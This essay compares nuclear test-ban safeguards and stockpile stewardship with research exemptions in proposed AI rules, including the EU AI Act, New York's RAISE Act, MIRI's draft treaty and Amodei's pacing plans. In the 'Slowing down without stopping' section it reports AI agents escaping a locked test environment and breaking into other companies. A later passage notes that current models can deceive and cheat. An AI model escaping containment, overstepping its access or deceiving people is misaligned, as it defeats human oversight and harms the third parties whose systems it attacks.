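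The government added the weapons already in service to the stockpile without a nuclear test, and the laboratory directors have never reported that a test was necessary. But none of these weapons was an entirely new nuclear design. For the B61-11, for example, the laboratories put tested nuclear parts in a stronger case, which let the bomb destroy targets that earlier bombs could not. They did this before most of the expensive stewardship machines existed.

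The critics were right that a test ban would not stop the United States from acquiring new military capabilities. But Holdren and colleagues have so far been right that new weapons would use only nuclear designs with a history of testing. The government has said that the W93 will also rely on nuclear designs it has already deployed or tested.

Policy has changed more than the technical record. Prager and Córdova Carrizales quote the original 1994 stewardship strategy as saying "No new weapons are being designed." The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review rejected a fixed policy against new nuclear capabilities. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) included the W80-4, W87-1 and W93, all to be completed without explosive tests. In 2026 GAO counted five modernisation programmes, with individual cost estimates from about $100 million to $28 billion.

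The NNSA went further in April 2026, when Williams told Congress that scientific stewardship alone would no longer define the agency and that it wanted a "more diverse" deterrent. Its plans include at least two "novel" weapons labeled Rapid Capability, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Other governments now have more reason to doubt the assurances the United States gave in the 1990s about new types of weapon, more because of new policy than because of any laboratory discovery.

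In 2014 France opened a laser comparable to Livermore's, and satellite pictures show that China is building a fusion laboratory with an experimental bay about 50 percent larger than the American one. Prager and Córdova Carrizales see these projects as a sign that stewardship contributes to an arms race. They are some evidence of this, but the United States, France and China may all have needed a substitute for testing, and fusion research also has civilian uses.

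### Evidence that would settle the argument

Opponents' strongest evidence would be a serious defect in a deployed warhead that the laboratories could not resolve without an explosive test. It would count against stewardship only if the laboratories had shown that more experiments, a replacement part or a different warhead could not solve the problem. A test that only gave a quicker answer would be weaker evidence. Officials have reported no such defect in the 34 years since the last American test. This is substantial evidence for stewardship, but the weapons are becoming older than any the country has ever tested.

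Making predictions in advance would test the simulations better than waiting for a failure. Before each experiment with Scorpius, the laboratories could record what they expected old and new plutonium to do, and outside scientists with access to secret data could compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions were usually right, scientists would have more reason to trust the simulations than their ability to reproduce old tests. Repeated surprises would strengthen the case for nuclear testing, or at least for rebuilding weapons with larger margins.

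The new weapons could settle the critics' claim. If the directors certified an unfamiliar nuclear design as confidently as they certify existing warheads, and the military accepted it without a test, stewardship would have made a new design usable without testing, which the critics feared and Holdren and colleagues thought impossible. If the directors asked for a test, that would support the opponents' view that new designs need explosions. It would also confirm the critics' 1999 prediction that research on new or altered warheads would create pressure to resume testing. The Arms Control Association reported that Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump, was already arguing in 2024 that new weapons needed real tests and not only computer models.

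A test ordered to impress Russia or China would resolve much less uncertainty. One successful explosion of an existing warhead would confirm that one weapon worked on one day, which few people on either side doubt. Holdren and colleagues noted that most purposes of testing, such as developing a weapon or exploring its physics, require many explosions.

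## Research exemptions in proposals to restrict AI

Negotiators of the test bans had to decide how much weapons research to leave unrestricted, and lawmakers now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs its tasks well. Some researchers, including senior people at the companies that build the models, fear that this work will produce systems nobody can control. But most of the laws and proposals that would restrict the work exempt some of it.

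A research exemption commits a government to less than a safeguard does. Kennedy told senators that the country would keep testing underground and would have the staff and funds to do so, whereas a law that exempts AI research only allows the research to continue.

### Two laws with room for research

The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, as well as providers of general-purpose models. Article 2 excludes research, development and prototyping until a system or model reaches the market, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The article also excludes systems built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Any other system remains covered even when scientists use it in their research, according to an explanatory passage on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A university can therefore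 build a model purely to study it without falling under the Act, but a commercial chatbot is still covered when a laboratory buys it.

For the most advanced AI, the exclusion for work before release probably matters more. A company may train a powerful model and let its own engineers use it for months before any customer sees it. This internal use arguably already brings the model under the Act, but the wording is open to dispute.

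The Act also excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons, which are that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that international law already governs military activity. Negotiators settled this exclusion in the last stage of their talks. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the exclusion's limits are uncertain because national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, a system that watches crowds for terrorists might serve both purposes.

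Developers and governments judge for themselves whether their work qualifies for these exclusions. They need no advance approval, so a regulator or a court would have to dispute their claim afterwards.

New York's RAISE Act has a narrower exemption. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act applies to "frontier" models, those trained with the most computation. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish safety protocols. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the exceptions: accredited colleges and universities, to the extent that they do academic research, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's similar law,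 SB 53, uses the same thresholds but has no explicit exemption for universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prevented a company from avoiding the rules by having a university build its product. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that if a university sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer would take on the duties of a large developer.

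A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The university exemption probably does little to weaken the law, since few universities could afford to train a model large enough to be covered. The law also works mainly through disclosure, so a company that follows it can continue its research.

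### A treaty that would restrict research too

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has proposed something much closer to a test ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The halt would last until someone could build such a system safely, which might take decades.

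The draft sorts training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum these limits would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another that large.

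An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The United States and China could also rely on their own intelligence services.

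Scher and colleagues did not think a limit on computation would be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods double the value of each operation every year. After *t* years, a training run of *C* operations would match a run of *C* × 2*ᵗ* operations when the treaty began. A developer who obeyed the limit could then match DeepSeek-R1 after two years. Within seven years, a run small enough to need no approval would match what a run at the upper limit could do when the treaty began.

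So the draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. This goes further than any test ban. The CTBT did not restrict calculations, and John Holum had argued that nobody could verify a ban on them. Scher and colleagues would try to check on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. These methods might expose a large secret programme, but a small group that had a good idea and needed few chips would be much harder to find.

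Governments could instead ban the most advanced work everywhere except in a shared international laboratory. No country would then fall behind by complying, and experts would have somewhere to work. But the laboratory's staff would be building what the ban was meant to delay. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as one of the alternatives to their own plan. They think the only acceptable course is to hold off building superintelligence until people know how to control it, and sharing a laboratory would not supply that knowledge.

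### Slowing down without stopping

Many people at AI companies want milder measures. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

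In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they were asking for preparation and not yet for anyone to slow down. The letter therefore left all current work permitted.

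Dario Amodei, who signed it and runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which their models become more capable, but added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

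On 30 November Amodei offered principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more capable successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists further elements, such as safety tests that would let the government block a model and thresholds that companies must meet before advancing.

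Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a company started using a new model for research every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8 percent of that interval, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half. Research would be delayed by less than this, because engineers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

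A broader bill from two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill has little chance of passing in a Congress with a Republican majority.

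President Trump opposes such restraints. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the day before the bill appeared, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He had already issued an executive order that suggested ways to attack state laws like New York's. But his administration has accepted some checks. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

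### The jobs the safeguards did

AI texts contain provisions that do some of the same jobs as the test ban safeguards.

| Job | Closest provision for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Continued research (Safeguard A) | The EU's research exclusions; smaller training runs in MIRI's draft | Permits work without promising to fund it |
| Keeping experts (B) | New York's support for Empire AI; a public computing cloud in California's law | Helps public research, while most frontier developers work for companies |
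| Readiness to resume (C) | The Sanders–Casar pause, which ends when a regulator has rules in place | Says when work may restart, but pays nobody to stay ready |
| Monitoring (D and E) | Embedded evaluators; tracking of chips | Looks inside companies, including those at home |
| Exit (F) | The power to revise the limits in MIRI's draft | Adjusts the restraint instead of ending it |

Continued research is the closest parallel to the test ban safeguards, since all of these proposals allow some research. The need to retain experts, which motivated Safeguard B, is almost absent in AI because researchers work in a growing industry. A government that wanted to slow the technology might even welcome some of them leaving the field, but it would still need people who understood the most advanced models well enough to inspect them.

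Safeguard C funded test sites so that the United States would be ready to end a restraint quickly, while "Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools so that governments would be ready to impose one quickly. Amodei similarly reverses Safeguard F. The United States promised to leave the CTBT if it lost confidence in its warheads, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say who would make that judgement or on what evidence, whereas Safeguard F named the officials and gave them a yearly deadline.

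Monitoring has changed the most. Safeguards D and E improved American knowledge of what other countries were doing, but no outsider was stationed in the American weapons laboratories to check that the United States was keeping its own promises. Embedded evaluators would do that kind of checking inside the AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the arrangement was already falling short by December 2026. He credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says they have withheld some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property.

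### What exemptions are good for

Safety research is the best reason to leave some AI work unrestricted. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries people now. He compares studying them to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can examine those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, which means making a model reliably pursue what people intend.

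Anthropic's own delay is a small example of how a company might use the time. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number does not show how serious the issues were, and fixing them does not solve alignment, but putting off other work evidently allowed the company to do some useful work.

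This argument supports access to existing models better than it supports training new ones. Scher and colleagues would also let people use existing models, and they say their research ban is narrowly aimed, so a lot of safety work could continue under a far stricter treaty. The two sides disagree about whether researchers can learn enough from today's models or must build more capable ones to learn how those go wrong. Robert Barker raised a similar issue when he complained that nuclear testing had stopped too early for stewardship.

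Medicine is another reason. Amodei, who mentions that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That forecast is very optimistic, but losing even a much smaller benefit to a long halt would matter. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial capabilities. A government could try to exempt only medical models, but it would then have to judge whether a model that could design medicines could also design biological weapons, a use the Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit.

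Exemptions can also reduce the number of opponents. New York exempted its universities, and the EU exempted its members' armed forces. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. He presents this as a way to slow the largest companies while helping smaller competitors, but the exemptions also give those competitors less reason to lobby against the rules.

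The history of the test bans gives this reasoning some support, since the Chiefs would hardly have accepted the LTBT without underground testing. It also gives some reason for suspicion, because the weapons laboratories' request for stewardship money could have been a technical need or a demand made in return for their support. Anthropic is in a similar position. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it supports limits under which it could continue to train and sell models. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of that sale, though he prefers to judge the proposal on its content. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to want outside evidence for the claim that safety requires continued training, though it does not make the argument wrong.

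### When research is the thing to be restricted

The main objection to these exemptions is that permitted research may produce the capability the restraint was meant to prevent. AI models now do part of this research. According to The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. An exemption for work inside a company before release could therefore cover the activity that Amodei wants to slow down.

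Disarmament campaigners made a similar complaint about stewardship, but weapons designers could not fully trust an unfamiliar warhead without a nuclear test. AI research both creates the product and tests it, since a developer can run a new model as soon as it exists and see what it can do.

Critics of Amodei's plan say that it would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who wrote the ban bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, answered the November essay by insisting that the country must forbid AI "too powerful for humans to control". Zvi agrees with much of the proposed legislation but doubts that the rules would be effective, because a determined company could satisfy the wording of a risk-report requirement without revealing much. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei's objection about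 authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so his remaining reasons against it would be his belief that companies can build AI safely and his hopes for its benefits.

If a government restrains its companies but exempts its armed forces, rivals cannot tell what the military programmes are doing and have a reason to start their own. China's reaction to the September essay resembled India's complaints about the CTBT. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony". Like India, China has its own interests in making this charge, but an exemption for American defence work would make it easier to believe.

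### Where the comparison with nuclear testing fails

A nuclear explosion is a distinct event that seismic instruments can record from thousands of kilometres away. The hardest disputes under the CTBT concern very small explosions. In AI, only very large-scale training leaves comparable traces, because it needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues base their inspections on those traces. They warn that progress in AI capabilities or methods could weaken their proposed treaty, and any method that needed fewer chips would leave inspectors less to look for.

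A limit of 10²⁴ operations is also a less natural line than zero yield, which rests on a physical difference. It is closer to the TTBT's 150-kiloton cap, which negotiators could have set higher or lower. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so they chose a cautious number. But the same amount of training computation produces a more capable model every year, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion did as much damage in 1990 as in 1974.

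The Sanders–Casar bill avoids this problem by defining superintelligence by what a system can do, and it includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. This definition is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to enforce in time. Inspectors can count chips before training begins, but they usually can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold until someone has built it.

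The ability to test nuclear weapons decays when testing stops, so Safeguard C had to pay to preserve it, but the ability to develop AI could grow during a pause. If governments stopped only large training runs, software researchers would keep finding better methods and factories could keep making chips. The first developer to resume could then apply several years of improvements at once. This resembles the Soviet return to testing in 1961, except that AI developers could prepare without a test site. A promise to stay ready to resume, which reassured senators in 1963, would make an AI pause more dangerous. This risk is a strong reason to include research limits in a long pause, even though inspectors would find them the hardest part of Scher and colleagues' treaty to check.

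Ownership also matters. The US government owns the weapons laboratories, and Congress could compensate them for a ban by funding stewardship. Private companies build most of the leading AI models and compete for customers and investors, so a research grant would be poor compensation for a delayed product. A company mainly wants assurance that its rivals will wait too, and Amodei argues that coordination would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Such an agreement could start sooner than a federal law, but any company that thought a competitor was cheating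 could leave.

The politics also differ, because Kennedy and Clinton wanted their treaties and had to persuade doubters. In 2026 several heads of AI companies are asking for some restraint while the president resists it, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. No president has asked the Senate to approve a treaty limiting AI development, so nobody knows which kinds of research a hesitant senator would insist on protecting.
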